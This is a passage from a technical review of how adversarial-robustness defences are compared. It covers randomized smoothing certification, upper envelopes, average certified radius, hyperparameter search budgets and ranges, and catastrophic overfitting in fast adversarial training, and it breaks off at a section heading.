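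Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so researchers usually run the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, that limit is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, so the largest radius this method can certify is about 3.8σ.

Turning the simplified formula round shows why different noise levels suit different radii. To certify a radius r, the base network must be right on at least a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies:

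| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.5 | out of reach | 99.9% | 93.3% |

More noise lowers the share the network has to get right, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. In experiments from *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the average certified radius grew with σ up to a point between 0.5 and 1.0, then shrank.

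Cohen and colleagues' four CIFAR-10 networks show the same trade-off. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at each radius:

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 60 | 43 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 39 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 | 10 |

Each of the four networks is the best of them at some radius.

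### The upper envelope

The upper envelope of a set of networks is the highest certified accuracy that any of them reaches at each radius. It can beat a rival that none of the networks beats, as in this invented example:

| | Radius 0.25 (%) | Radius 0.75 (%) | Radius 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, σ = 0.25 | 64 | 38 | 0 |
| Network B, σ = 0.5 | 56 | 43 | 15 |
| Network C, σ = 1.0 | 42 | 33 | 20 |
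| Envelope of A, B and C | 64 | 43 | 20 |
| Rival, one network | 62 | 41 | 18 |

The rival method beats each of the three networks at two of the three radii but loses to their envelope at all three. Training the rival at two more noise levels might well give it a higher envelope.

An envelope is useful to someone who knows which radius matters and can train for it, because it shows how well a method does at each such radius. But nobody can deploy the envelope as a single classifier, and adding networks can only raise it. If the real spread between configurations is 2 points, then by the formula for the expected maximum, the best of 125 networks is expected to score about 3 points above the best of four, even if the two methods are equally good.

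### About 350 networks against four

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which combines smoothing with adversarial training. The training attack searches for changes to images that fool the smoothed classifier, and the base network then trains on noisy copies of the altered images.

For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues searched over four noise levels, four limits on the training attack, four numbers of noise samples, five numbers of attack steps and two attacks, which makes 640 combinations. Their appendix lists results for about 350 networks, compared with four from Cohen and colleagues. Salman and colleagues say that they plot upper envelopes, and they print the results for each network, so readers can check how much the search contributed.

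Their main CIFAR-10 results include one row of nine certified accuracies for SmoothAdv, at radii from 0.25 to 2.25. The clean accuracy of the networks used for that row falls from 85% at the smallest radius to 44% at the largest. The networks also have seven different abstention rates (how often the certification procedure returns no answer), so the row comes from at least seven networks. The baseline's row comes from at least three.

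The appendix allows a fairer comparison. Results in the table below are for one SmoothAdv configuration, with an attack limit of 1.0, two attack steps and one noise sample, and only the noise level varies. This gives four networks for each of the two training attacks, the same number as the baseline has.

| Best certified accuracy (%) at radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
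| Cohen and colleagues, four networks | 60 | 43 | 23 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| SmoothAdv, four networks, one attack | 63 | 45 | 25 | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| SmoothAdv, four networks, the other attack | 64 | 53 | 33 | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| SmoothAdv, main results from the full search | 73 | 58 | 38 | 29 | 18 | 16 |

SmoothAdv is ahead in every column, even with four networks, so the search alone does not explain its advantage. But its lead at radius 1.0 is 2 points with one attack, 10 with the other and 15 after the full search. Some of that increase comes from stronger training attacks, which are part of the method but take more computation. The baseline had no comparable search over its own settings.

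The baseline's scores also differ within the paper. At radius 2.25 the appendix gives the 8% shown here, but the main results give 4%, which makes SmoothAdv's lead look like 12 points instead of 8.

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues compared 24 networks with three. SmoothAdv still led by 7 to 11 points, although they certified only 500 images.

### How later papers represented SmoothAdv

A later paper can make the opposite mistake by comparing its new method with only a few of the older method's networks. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared several methods using one network for each method at each of three noise levels. CAT-RS, a method from 2023, did better than SmoothAdv at almost every radius. The next table takes the best of the three networks for each method and adds the SmoothAdv results from 2019:

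| Radius | SmoothAdv, best of three (%) | CAT-RS, best of three (%) | SmoothAdv, 2019 search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 58.8 | 58 |
| 1.0 | 33.7 | 38.5 | 38 |
| 1.25 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 24.0 | 27.1 | 29 |
| 1.75 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 24 |
| 2.0 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 18 |

At radius 1.0, CAT-RS leads SmoothAdv by 4.8 points when each method has three networks, but it leads the 2019 SmoothAdv envelope by only half a point. At radius 1.5, it trails that envelope by about 2 points. Much of the apparent progress between 2019 and 2023 could therefore come from a difference in how many SmoothAdv networks people counted. These results don't make SmoothAdv the better method, because its envelope needed far more networks.

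Luck probably explains only a little of the 2019 envelope's height. Salman and colleagues chose the best networks on the test images, which can inflate the scores. But if chance moves each score by 0.3 points, as in many of the earlier examples, the expected inflation from 350 networks is at most √(2 ln n) spreads, or about one point, while the gaps between the two SmoothAdv columns reach 6 points.

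### Average certified radius

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier with one number, the average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, because an image with certified radius R adds to the curve from 0 to R.

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 smoothing papers published between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the base model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius (ACR) without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

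Their main objection is that ACR gives too much weight to easy images. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76 to the radius. Going from failure on every noisy copy of an image to correct answers on three quarters of them adds only 0.67. An image with p_A below one half contributes zero under the simplified formula, so raising its p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 does not change ACR.

They illustrate the problem with two classifiers on a balanced two-class test set. One always gives the same answer, so it misclassifies half the images. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its majority answer is always correct. With σ = 1, their ACRs depend on the number of noisy copies:

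| Noisy copies per image | ACR, always the same answer | ACR, right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice. With the usual 100,000 copies, the useless classifier wins easily, by about 1.9 to 1.3.

Something close to this happened in Salman and colleagues' search. One of their CIFAR-10 runs with σ = 1 evidently collapsed, since it certified 10% of the images at every radius, as a network would if it always predicted the same one of the ten classes. At radius 2.25, that is higher than the 8% the appendix gives for the baseline. The collapsed network's ACR would be about 0.38, compared with 0.534 for a working network that Sun and colleagues trained with plain Gaussian noise at the same σ.

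Sun and colleagues then set out to raise ACR by focusing on easy images. They dropped hard images partway through training, used the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would make the network misclassify those. This gave the highest ACR in their CIFAR-10 comparison at all three noise levels. At σ = 1, it raised ACR from 0.534 to 0.844 but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 42.0%.

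Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using ACR, and it does look hard to defend as a way of ranking methods. They also claim that existing methods improve easy images at the expense of hard ones, but this depends partly on comparing networks at a fixed σ. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS is worse than plain Gaussian training at radii 0 and 0.25. But someone interested in a radius of 0.25 would choose σ = 0.25, where CAT-RS scores 68.1% and Gaussian training 66.7%. If we take the best of each method's three networks at each radius, CAT-RS is ahead at every radius in their results except 0. Sun and colleagues themselves recommend reporting the best result across noise levels, and they accept that the field has made real progress.

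When comparisons use different numbers of noisy copies, they suggest publishing the whole distribution of p_A over the test images. Readers can then see whether one network does at least as well as another at every level of p_A above one half.

### Trade-off weights in adversarial training

In adversarial training, the weight β in TRADES is much like σ, because each value produces a different network. If one method has higher robust accuracy and the other has higher clean accuracy, those scores alone do not show which method is better, because either might score higher on both measures if its weight were changed.

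Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, gave an early example of how much the choice can matter. They tuned adversarial training on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, by varying the training epsilon and the share of each batch that they replaced with adversarial examples. They ran one search for robust accuracy alone and another that allowed clean accuracy to fall by at most 14 points from the 99.3% of ordinary training. Each search tried 50 configurations:

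| Selection rule | Share of adversarial examples | Training epsilon | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest robust accuracy | 0.48 | 0.049 | 70.9 | 40.0 |
| Same, with a limit on lost clean accuracy | 0.22 | 0.032 | 85.6 | 38.3 |

The first rule gains 1.7 points of robust accuracy and gives up 14.7 points of clean accuracy. A leaderboard sorted by robust accuracy would put that network first, though few people would choose to use it. (The robust accuracies come from PGD alone.)

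The cost in clean accuracy also varies widely between published networks. *VanillaBench* compares robust networks from the *RobustBench* leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. These are the average losses for the ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset | Average loss, all matches (points) | Average loss, exact matches only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
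| ImageNet | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The exact matches are more trustworthy, but CIFAR-100 has only ten. CIFAR-10 has 41, and their losses range from 2.2 to 15.8 points, a difference that a ranking by robust accuracy doesn't show.

But higher robust accuracy does not always come with lower clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98. Larger networks and extra training data can improve both scores, so the trade-off is clearest when only the weight changes.

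### Matching clean accuracy or comparing frontiers

One remedy is to adjust two methods until they have the same clean accuracy, then compare their robust accuracy. Duesterwald and colleagues' limit on lost accuracy is a loose version of this. Matching clean accuracy needs few networks once the right weights are known, and it gives a single number that is easy to understand.

The match has to be close, because small differences in clean accuracy can be worth a lot of robustness. In the 2019 TRADES results, raising β from 1 to 6 cost 3.7 points of clean accuracy and gained 7.5 points of robust accuracy, or about two points for one. The PGD-AT baseline's clean accuracy, 87.30%, lay between those of the two TRADES networks. A straight line between them gives TRADES about 51.8% robust accuracy at that level. Its lead is then 4.8 points, half the 9.57 reported for β = 6. (The real curve need not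 be straight, and the baseline had the other disadvantages described earlier.)

The same check works for smoothing at radius 0. At σ = 1, Sun and colleagues' SmoothAdv and CAT-RS networks have almost the same accuracy at radius 0 (43.7% and 43.2%), and CAT-RS never leads by more than 1.1 points at larger radii. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS leads by 4.8 points at radius 1.0 but is 3 points less accurate at radius 0.

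The weakness of matching methods on clean accuracy is that someone has to choose the level. If one method is better at 80% clean accuracy and the other at 88%, the result depends on which level is chosen.

Researchers can instead compare whole frontiers. They train networks with each method at several trade-off weights, plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and keep the networks that no other network from the same method beats on both. These networks form the method's frontier. If one method's frontier lies above the other's everywhere, that method is better however much a reader values clean accuracy. If the frontiers cross, the plot shows where the better method changes.

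Researchers should train the same number of networks for both methods, counting failed and discarded runs, because comparing 350 SmoothAdv networks with four from another method is a poor comparison. Equal numbers can still be unfair if one method takes much longer to train, or if it has more settings, so that the same number of networks covers them more thinly. Researchers should choose the frontier on validation images and score it on test images.

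A frontier is better evidence for a general claim about a method because it does not depend on one chosen level of clean accuracy, but it takes several times as much computing time. If there is only enough time for a few networks per method, matching the methods at one level of clean accuracy, fixed in advance, is more informative than comparing two sparse frontiers. The claim should then be limited to that level.

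## Search ranges and tuning budgets in an exhaustive search of 19,208 configurations

Comparing whole frontiers requires training many networks, and researchers rarely train enough to know what a different search would have found. Mendes and colleagues used about 50,000 GPU hours to address this problem. They trained networks across a grid of settings (19,208 configurations, by their count) and published all the results.

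### A grid for two phases of training

They used three networks: ResNet50 on ImageNet, ResNet18 on SVHN and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. A run could start with ordinary training and finish with adversarial training, and the learning rate, momentum and batch size could differ between the two phases. That gives nine settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, in each phase | 0.1, 0.01 |
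| Momentum, in each phase | 0, 0.9 (ImageNet: 0.9, 0.99) |
| Batch size, in each phase | 128, 256 (ImageNet: 256, 512) |
| Step size of the training attack | 0.01, 0.001 |
| Share of training given to the adversarial phase | 0, 30, 50, 70, 100% |
| Share of adversarial examples in each batch | 30, 50, 70, 100% |

Multiplying these gives 2⁷ × 5 × 4 = 2,560 configurations, or 320 if the two phases must share their settings. Mendes and colleagues also varied epsilon (two values per dataset), the number of steps in the training attack (1, 5, 10 or 20) and the number of epochs (1 to 16). Together, these would make over 300,000 combinations. Many are duplicates, since a run without an adversarial phase doesn't use that phase's learning rate. Without the duplicates, three networks at one epsilon and one training length give 19,224 configurations, so the published total probably doesn't count each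 epsilon and training length separately.

The search was exhaustive only within this grid. Seven of the nine settings had only two values, and the grid left out weight decay, which changed robust accuracy by nearly six points in Pang and colleagues' test. No run lasted more than 16 epochs, while the 21 methods that Pang and colleagues surveyed used 30 to 300. The paper mentions no repeat runs with other seeds and does not name the attack used to measure adversarial error. The grid is therefore better evidence about how settings interact than about how robust any of these networks could become.

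Even so, a full grid allows analyses that an ordinary results table doesn't. Because the best configuration on the grid is known, researchers can measure how far a smaller search falls short of it. They can also see what a setting does when all the others are well chosen, whereas changing one setting at a time leaves the others at their defaults. And they can replay a search by looking up each score instead of training a model, as Mendes and colleagues did 20 times for each of their search procedures.

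### Separate settings for ordinary and adversarial training

According to the paper's abstract, separate settings for the two phases cut error by up to 80% on clean images and 43% on adversarial ones. These are relative reductions, so a 43% cut would take an adversarial error of 50% down to 28.5%. They are also the largest reductions in a comparison where the ordinary phase could use any settings on the grid, including bad ones, and the adversarial phase either reused those settings or had its own chosen separately. If the ordinary phase used a bad learning rate, switching to a better one for the adversarial phase would reduce error a lot.

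For a researcher who tunes both phases, the relevant comparison is between the best configuration with separate settings and the best with shared ones. The largest reduction in error was about 30%, on SVHN, with the larger epsilon and only 30% of the epochs given to adversarial training. The geometric mean reduction over all cases was 9% for clean error and 5% for adversarial error. A 5% reduction would lower an adversarial error of 50% to 47.5%, and that 2.5-point difference is larger than the gap of one to two points between TRADES and PGD-AT.

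Some of this gain could be luck. For a given split of the epochs, the best of 512 configurations is compared with the best of 64 of them, so separate settings cannot do worse. But if all the configurations were equally good and runs varied by 0.3 points, the formula for the expected maximum gives an advantage of only 0.2 points. Unless these short runs were unusually noisy, most of the average gain is real.

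Mendes and colleagues suggest that the adversarial phase starts from a trained network and needs only small adjustments to the weights. In the ten cases with the largest reductions, the better networks did use lower learning rates and smaller batches in that phase. The benefit grew with epsilon. On SVHN, clean error fell by at least 50% in a tenth of the comparisons at an epsilon of 4/255, and by at least 65% in a tenth at 8/255.

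So if an author tunes the two phases separately for a new defence but reuses the settings from ordinary training for the baseline, they can choose from eight times as many configurations for the new defence.

### Cheap training as a guide to expensive training

Trials would take less compute if a configuration's result after training with a few attack steps predicted its result after training with many. Mendes and colleagues trained the same configurations with different numbers of attack steps and correlated the errors with those from 20-step training. On ImageNet, every correlation was above 0.95, even for one-step training. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, five or ten steps gave correlations above 0.80 and usually above 0.90. The one-step correlation was still high on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it was about 0.70 at the smaller epsilon, and the lowest value was 0.53. One-step training sometimes collapses,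 especially at a large epsilon, which would explain the weaker correlation.

Two sets of results can correlate highly over a whole grid and still rank the best configurations differently. Suppose adversarial errors vary across the grid with a standard deviation of 10 points. At a correlation of 0.95, predicting the result that takes more compute from the one that takes less still leaves an uncertainty of 10 × √(1 − 0.95²) = 3.1 points. The prediction is precise enough to rule out the worst configurations, but not to choose between the best two.

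Training with fewer attack steps saved a useful but not dramatic amount of time. On ImageNet, one-step training cut the median training time by 54% compared with 20 steps, and five-step training cut it by 42%. Mendes and colleagues then let a search procedure called taKG choose how many attack steps and epochs to use in each trial. On SVHN, it matched the final result of a version that could vary only the epochs, and did so 2.1 times as fast. The speed-up was 1.28 on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 the search took 22 hours, compared with 32 for the alternative. SVHN had the weakest correlations but the largest speed-up, so a proxy can be useful without being very accurate, presumably because taKG also tries promising configurations with the full number of steps and epochs.

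In a comparison of two defences, low-compute trials are safe for screening, but the final choice of configuration for each method should be based on full training runs. Otherwise, the comparison favours the method whose full training runs the low-compute trials approximate better.

### The expected best of n trials

If a random search draws n configurations independently, the chance that at least one is in the best fraction q is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For the best 5%, the chance is 23% after 5 trials, 40% after 10 and 95% after 59. The formula holds for any number of settings, but it doesn't measure how much better the best 5% are than the rest.

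Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. (*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already derived the expected best of n for comparing network architectures.) Someone who has run B random trials sorts the scores from lowest, v₍₁₎, to highest, v₍B₎. By the same reasoning as for normally distributed scores, the best of n draws from this list is no higher than v₍ᵢ₎ with probability (i/B)ⁿ. The expected best is therefore

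$$\hat{V}_n=\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^{n}\right].$$

The calculation needs no extra training, because it reuses the scores from the search.

Take two invented defences. Half of method A's configurations reach 50% robust accuracy and the other half reach 48%. A tenth of method B's configurations reach 53% and the rest reach only 45%. After n trials, the expected best is 50 − 2 × 0.5ⁿ for A and 53 − 8 × 0.9ⁿ for B:

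| Trials | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (%) | 49.00 | 49.94 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Method B (%) | 45.80 | 48.28 | 49.90 | 50.21 | 52.03 | 52.96 |

On average, A scores higher with 5 tuning trials and B scores higher with 50. A paper that reports only the final scores from one of these budgets would be accurate but would mislead a reader who has the other budget. Even with 5 trials, B has a 41% chance of finding a good configuration, and when it does, it beats A by three points.

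Dodge and colleagues found a crossing like this in real data. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on classifying sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score below 10 trials, and the network did above 10.

They also used the curves to estimate how much tuning earlier results would have needed. In one comparison of four language models, the simplest baseline matched its published score after 2 trials, but the newly proposed model needed 20. With a larger budget, all four did well above their published scores, and the order at the top depended on the budget. (The original authors had probably tuned by hand, so these numbers are equivalents and not a record of what they ran.)

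### Bias, variance and too few trials

The formula has a flaw that Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, identified. It allows the n draws to pick the same trial more than once, which a fresh search would almost never do, so its estimate is too low on average. The unbiased version considers only sets of n different trials:

$$\hat{U}_n=\sum_{i=n}^{B} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}.$$

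Suppose four trials scored 44, 47, 50 and 51, and we want the expected best of two. The original formula weights the scores by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives 49.5. The unbiased formula weights them by 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 50.0.

The bias can reverse a ranking. In a simulation based on real tuning results, Tang and colleagues compared two text classifiers with 25 trials each. Between 20 and 25 trials, the original formula ranked the wrong one higher on average. The researchers also tested 95% confidence intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores. By 20 trials, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

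Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that their formula was biased but still recommended it. In their simulations, the unbiased version varied more from one search to the next and had a larger mean squared error. They also drew small searches of 15 to 30 trials from 100 real trials, and using the unbiased version led to choosing the worse of two models more often. That test covered only n = B, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed and is therefore at its noisiest.

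Both sides have a point, but neither formula can make up for a small search. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials from the same tuning data. With either formula, the two samples led to opposite conclusions about whether one classifier ever overtakes the other. The difference between the formulas was small by comparison.

They suggest drawing a confidence band around the curve. Their method first finds limits on the share of configurations that score below each value, then raises those limits to the power n to get limits on the probability that the best of n trials scores below that value. A simpler calculation shows why the band has to be wide at the top. After 25 random trials, the best could, at 95% confidence, be as low as the 89th percentile of all configurations, because 0.05^(1/25) = 0.887. Up to 11% of configurations might therefore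 be better than any tried.

Lourie and colleagues also prefer the median best score to the mean. In the example above, B's median best score jumps from 45% to 53% at 7 trials, when B becomes more likely than not to beat A. But B's mean best score stays below A's until 10 trials.

### How the range picks the winner

All these curves describe one search range, and a different range can give a different curve. Suppose two defences both peak at 50% robust accuracy and lose 3 points for every factor of ten between the learning rate and its best value, which is 0.1 for defence A and 0.01 for defence B. If the search runs from 0.03 to 0.3, a range centred on A's best value, A can reach 50%, but B can reach only about 48.6%, at 0.03, however many trials or seeds are used.

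In this case the warning is visible, because B's best result lies at the edge of the range. The usual remedy is to extend the range until the score falls on both sides of the best value. In Pang and colleagues' table of three weight-decay values, the largest did best, so the table alone cannot show whether a larger one would do better.

Extra settings dilute a search. Suppose that each setting has to fall in the best quarter of its range for a configuration to be good. With two settings, one configuration in 16 is good, and 20 random trials have a 72% chance of finding one. With three settings the chance is 27%, and with four it is only 7.5%. Equal trials therefore put a defence with two extra weights at a disadvantage, unless those weights hardly matter. (Random search wastes nothing on a setting that has no effect. A grid does, because it repeats the other values for each value of the useless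 one.)

Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, studied optimisers, the rules that update a network's weights. They found that tuning more settings generally became more useful as the budget grew. Even so, the optimiser Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice at every budget over nine tasks.

### Opposite conclusions from two honest searches

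Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed that two reasonable search ranges can support opposite conclusions. They repeated a well-known CIFAR-10 experiment that tuned only Adam's learning rate, and Adam did worse than SGD, a simpler optimiser. When they also tuned a small constant added to a denominator in Adam's update, which researchers normally leave at its default, the difference disappeared.

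The values of the added constant that worked were between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². Adam normally divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A constant that large far exceeds the gradient sizes, so every weight gets the same divisor. The wider search range had therefore let Adam behave almost like SGD with momentum, the optimiser it was being compared with. It is fair to ask whether this still counts as Adam. The same question arises in certified training, where SABR becomes IBP when its box covers the whole region.

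Cooper and colleagues wrote the danger as a condition in modal logic, the logic of what is possible. Let p be a claim such as "SGD beats Adam", let Bp mean that a researcher concludes p from the search results, and let ◇ₜ mean that someone could bring something about with an expected computing time of at most t. A procedure is safe from deception when

$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t B p \;\wedge\; \Diamond_t B\neg p\right),$$

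so no choice of ranges and seeds within that time could lead the researcher to p while another choice leads to its opposite. They imagine a demon making the choices, but only as a worst case, and an honest author who picks one range by habit can end up in the same place.

Their general remedy is a sceptical researcher, who concludes p only if an ordinary researcher would and no search within time t could have led that ordinary researcher to "not p". The sceptic therefore can't be led to both conclusions within time t. If the sceptic can be led to p, no search within that time leads an ordinary researcher to "not p", and the sceptic accepts "not p" only when an ordinary researcher would.

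This rule is hard to apply, because nobody can check every possible search. They therefore offer a version for random search that splits the trials into R groups of K and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The guarantee needs

$$R \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}},$$

where γ limits how much two permitted search distributions can differ. At worst, one may make a configuration e^γ times as likely as the other does. For K = 10 and a time of 1,000 trials, γ = 0.1 requires 17 groups, but γ = 1 requires 1,485, or 14,850 trials. The guarantee is affordable only when everyone already agrees closely on the range. And if one range contains values that another leaves out, γ is infinite. That was the situation in the Adam example, where one search fixed the constant and the other varied it.

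Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule in their practical test. They trained 200 networks with each of three optimisers, drew small random samples of the results 10,000 times, and counted how often the majority of a sample supported each conclusion. In 79% of the draws, SGD did not beat Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, but one who requires 80% would conclude nothing, so the outcome depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. The draws also all come from one search range, which had first been adjusted until Adam did well. They therefore show how much results vary by chance within that range, but not how they would change with a different one.

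The formal result is less useful than the accompanying advice that researchers should explain how they chose the search range. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that restates the argument, treats avoiding this kind of deception as being as important as reproducibility. Repeating a perfectly reproducible search also reproduces the bias from its range. Yet when Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018, only 8% gave the limits of their search and 10% gave the number of trials.

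### Equal trials, equal compute and equal effort

Equal numbers of trials are easy to check, but the trials may not require the same amount of computation. In the sentiment example, a run of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a run of the neural network took 39 seconds on a GPU. Ten trials, the number at which the network catches up, therefore take 16 seconds for logistic regression and six and a half minutes for the network.

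Comparing methods at equal compute instead of equal numbers of trials can reverse a result. If each trial of method A from the earlier example takes one GPU hour and each trial of B takes four, then 20 hours allow 20 trials of A and 5 of B, and A leads by 1.7 points. With 20 trials each, B leads by 2.0. Equal compute is the right standard for someone who wants the best network they can train with a fixed amount of compute. It is a poor way to find out which method is better when well tuned, because it cuts short the search for the slower method, which among adversarial defences is often the PGD-AT baseline.

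Human effort is the hardest to equalise. Years of practice have narrowed the range that people search for a popular baseline, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure how much that helps. Researchers who propose a new defence have a hidden advantage too, since they may have spent months learning which values work before running the first trial they count.

If a method wins with the smaller tuning budget, tuning it further would only increase its lead, whereas a win with the larger budget may come from the method, the budget or both. A new defence run in one configuration that beats a baseline tuned over 125 has therefore passed a much harder test than it would have with the budgets swapped.

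Teja S and colleagues deal with human effort by defining an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its settings, which must be the same for every task. They sample many configurations from this distribution, store the results, and resample them to estimate how well a search with any given budget would do. They describe this as free of arbitrary human choices, apart from the distribution itself. That is a large exception, and they had to estimate the distributions for Adam and SGD because nobody had published any. But their definition makes the choice visible to readers, and an optimiser scores worse if its inventor specifies too wide or too narrow a range.

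Dahl and colleagues built similar rules into AlgoPerf, their 2023 benchmark for training algorithms. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its first competition, which drew 18 entries. Entrants in one division supplied a single search range for all tasks, and the organisers drew five configurations from it and kept the one that reached a target score fastest. They repeated this tuning five times and took the median. In the other division, entries had to tune themselves, and the time this took counted as training time. The organisers also used slightly altered tasks that entrants had not seen, to penalise algorithms that suited only the published tasks.

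The winner of the first division trained about 28% faster than its baseline, and the winner of the second trained about 8% faster than its own. The second winner was also about 10% faster than the first division's tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both could train. So a method with nothing to tune can beat a tuned one, and comparing only the best possible configurations would not show that advantage.

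On one image task, only one entry in the first division reliably reached the target, although the organisers had set it with the same procedure they used for the other tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the search range used to set the target may have suited this task particularly well. Three other algorithms, including the baseline, reached the target in at least one of their five tuning repeats and just missed it in the rest. A paper with one search per method could have reported any of these three as a success or a failure, depending on luck.

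### Applying the optimiser rules to defences

Much of this applies directly to adversarial defences. The inventors of a defence could publish a search range with it, fixed before testing and used for every dataset, so that others could tune the defence as intended. Repeating the whole search, not just the winning run, would show how much the result depends on which configurations were sampled.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than the competition's total suggests. Scoring all the entries took about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines, nearly eight times the computing in Mendes and colleagues' grid. But five searches of five trials are only 25 runs, which would take one GPU about two days at the speed Pan and Yao measured for PGD-AT on CIFAR-10.

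Choosing the score is harder. AlgoPerf measures the time an algorithm takes to reach a fixed target, but a defence has two scores, clean and robust accuracy. Its inventors would also have to fix the trade-off between them in advance. If the search scores configurations with a weak attack, a longer search finds more that happen to withstand only that attack. A bigger tuning budget therefore needs a stronger attack on the validation images as well as in the final test.

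## Fast adversarial training with the same settings for all, or tuning for each

Anyone comparing twenty defences has to decide whether to train them all with the same settings or to tune each one. Shared settings require much less computation and leave less room to favour one method by tuning it more than the others. But no set of values suits every method equally well. Two papers from 2026 took different approaches to this choice for fast adversarial training, where tuning is especially awkward because the methods are meant to train quickly. Both tested many of the same methods on the same network, but some of their results are very different.

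### How single-step training collapses

Fast methods save time by replacing PGD's ten small steps with one large one, usually the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Each update of the weights then takes two gradient computations instead of eleven. Plain FGSM training tends to fail, though. At some point, often within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero. Accuracy under the single-step attack rises at the same time and can even exceed clean accuracy. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and most networks trained with one step do not recover from it. (The robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues studied is a slower decline over many epochs.)

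*SORA* reports results for one such network, trained on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255. It correctly classified 91.33% of the test images after a single attack step of 5/255, but only 38.17% after a smaller step of 3/255. A PGD attack limited to 3/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.19%. The network had learned to classify images some way along the attack's path, but it still misclassified images closer to the original.

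An approximation shows how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and let p hold the sign of each entry of g, so that a step of size α moves the image by αp. To second order,

$$L(x+\alpha p)\;\approx\; L(x)+\alpha\,\|g\|_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\alpha^2,$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, and κ measures how strongly the loss curves downwards along the step. If κ is positive, the loss peaks at α* = ‖g‖₁/κ and is back to its starting value at 2α*. A longer step produces an image that is easier than the original. The network then gets no practice on the harder images in between. PGD largely avoids this because it recomputes the direction after each small step.

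SORA, the paper's proposed method, estimates α* during training. Updating the weights already requires a backward pass through the altered image, so SORA compares the gradient there with the one at the starting point to measure how fast the slope is changing. It averages this estimate over batches and uses it to limit the step for the next batch. SORA has three settings of its own: how quickly the average changes, a constant that scales the estimate, and a maximum step.

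Four other methods address the problem differently, and each has at least one number to choose. FGSM-RS starts from a random point within epsilon of the image. N-FGSM adds twice as much noise and doesn't pull the result back inside that limit. ELLE adds a penalty when the loss near an image departs from a straight line, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

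### A leaderboard that standardises the attack

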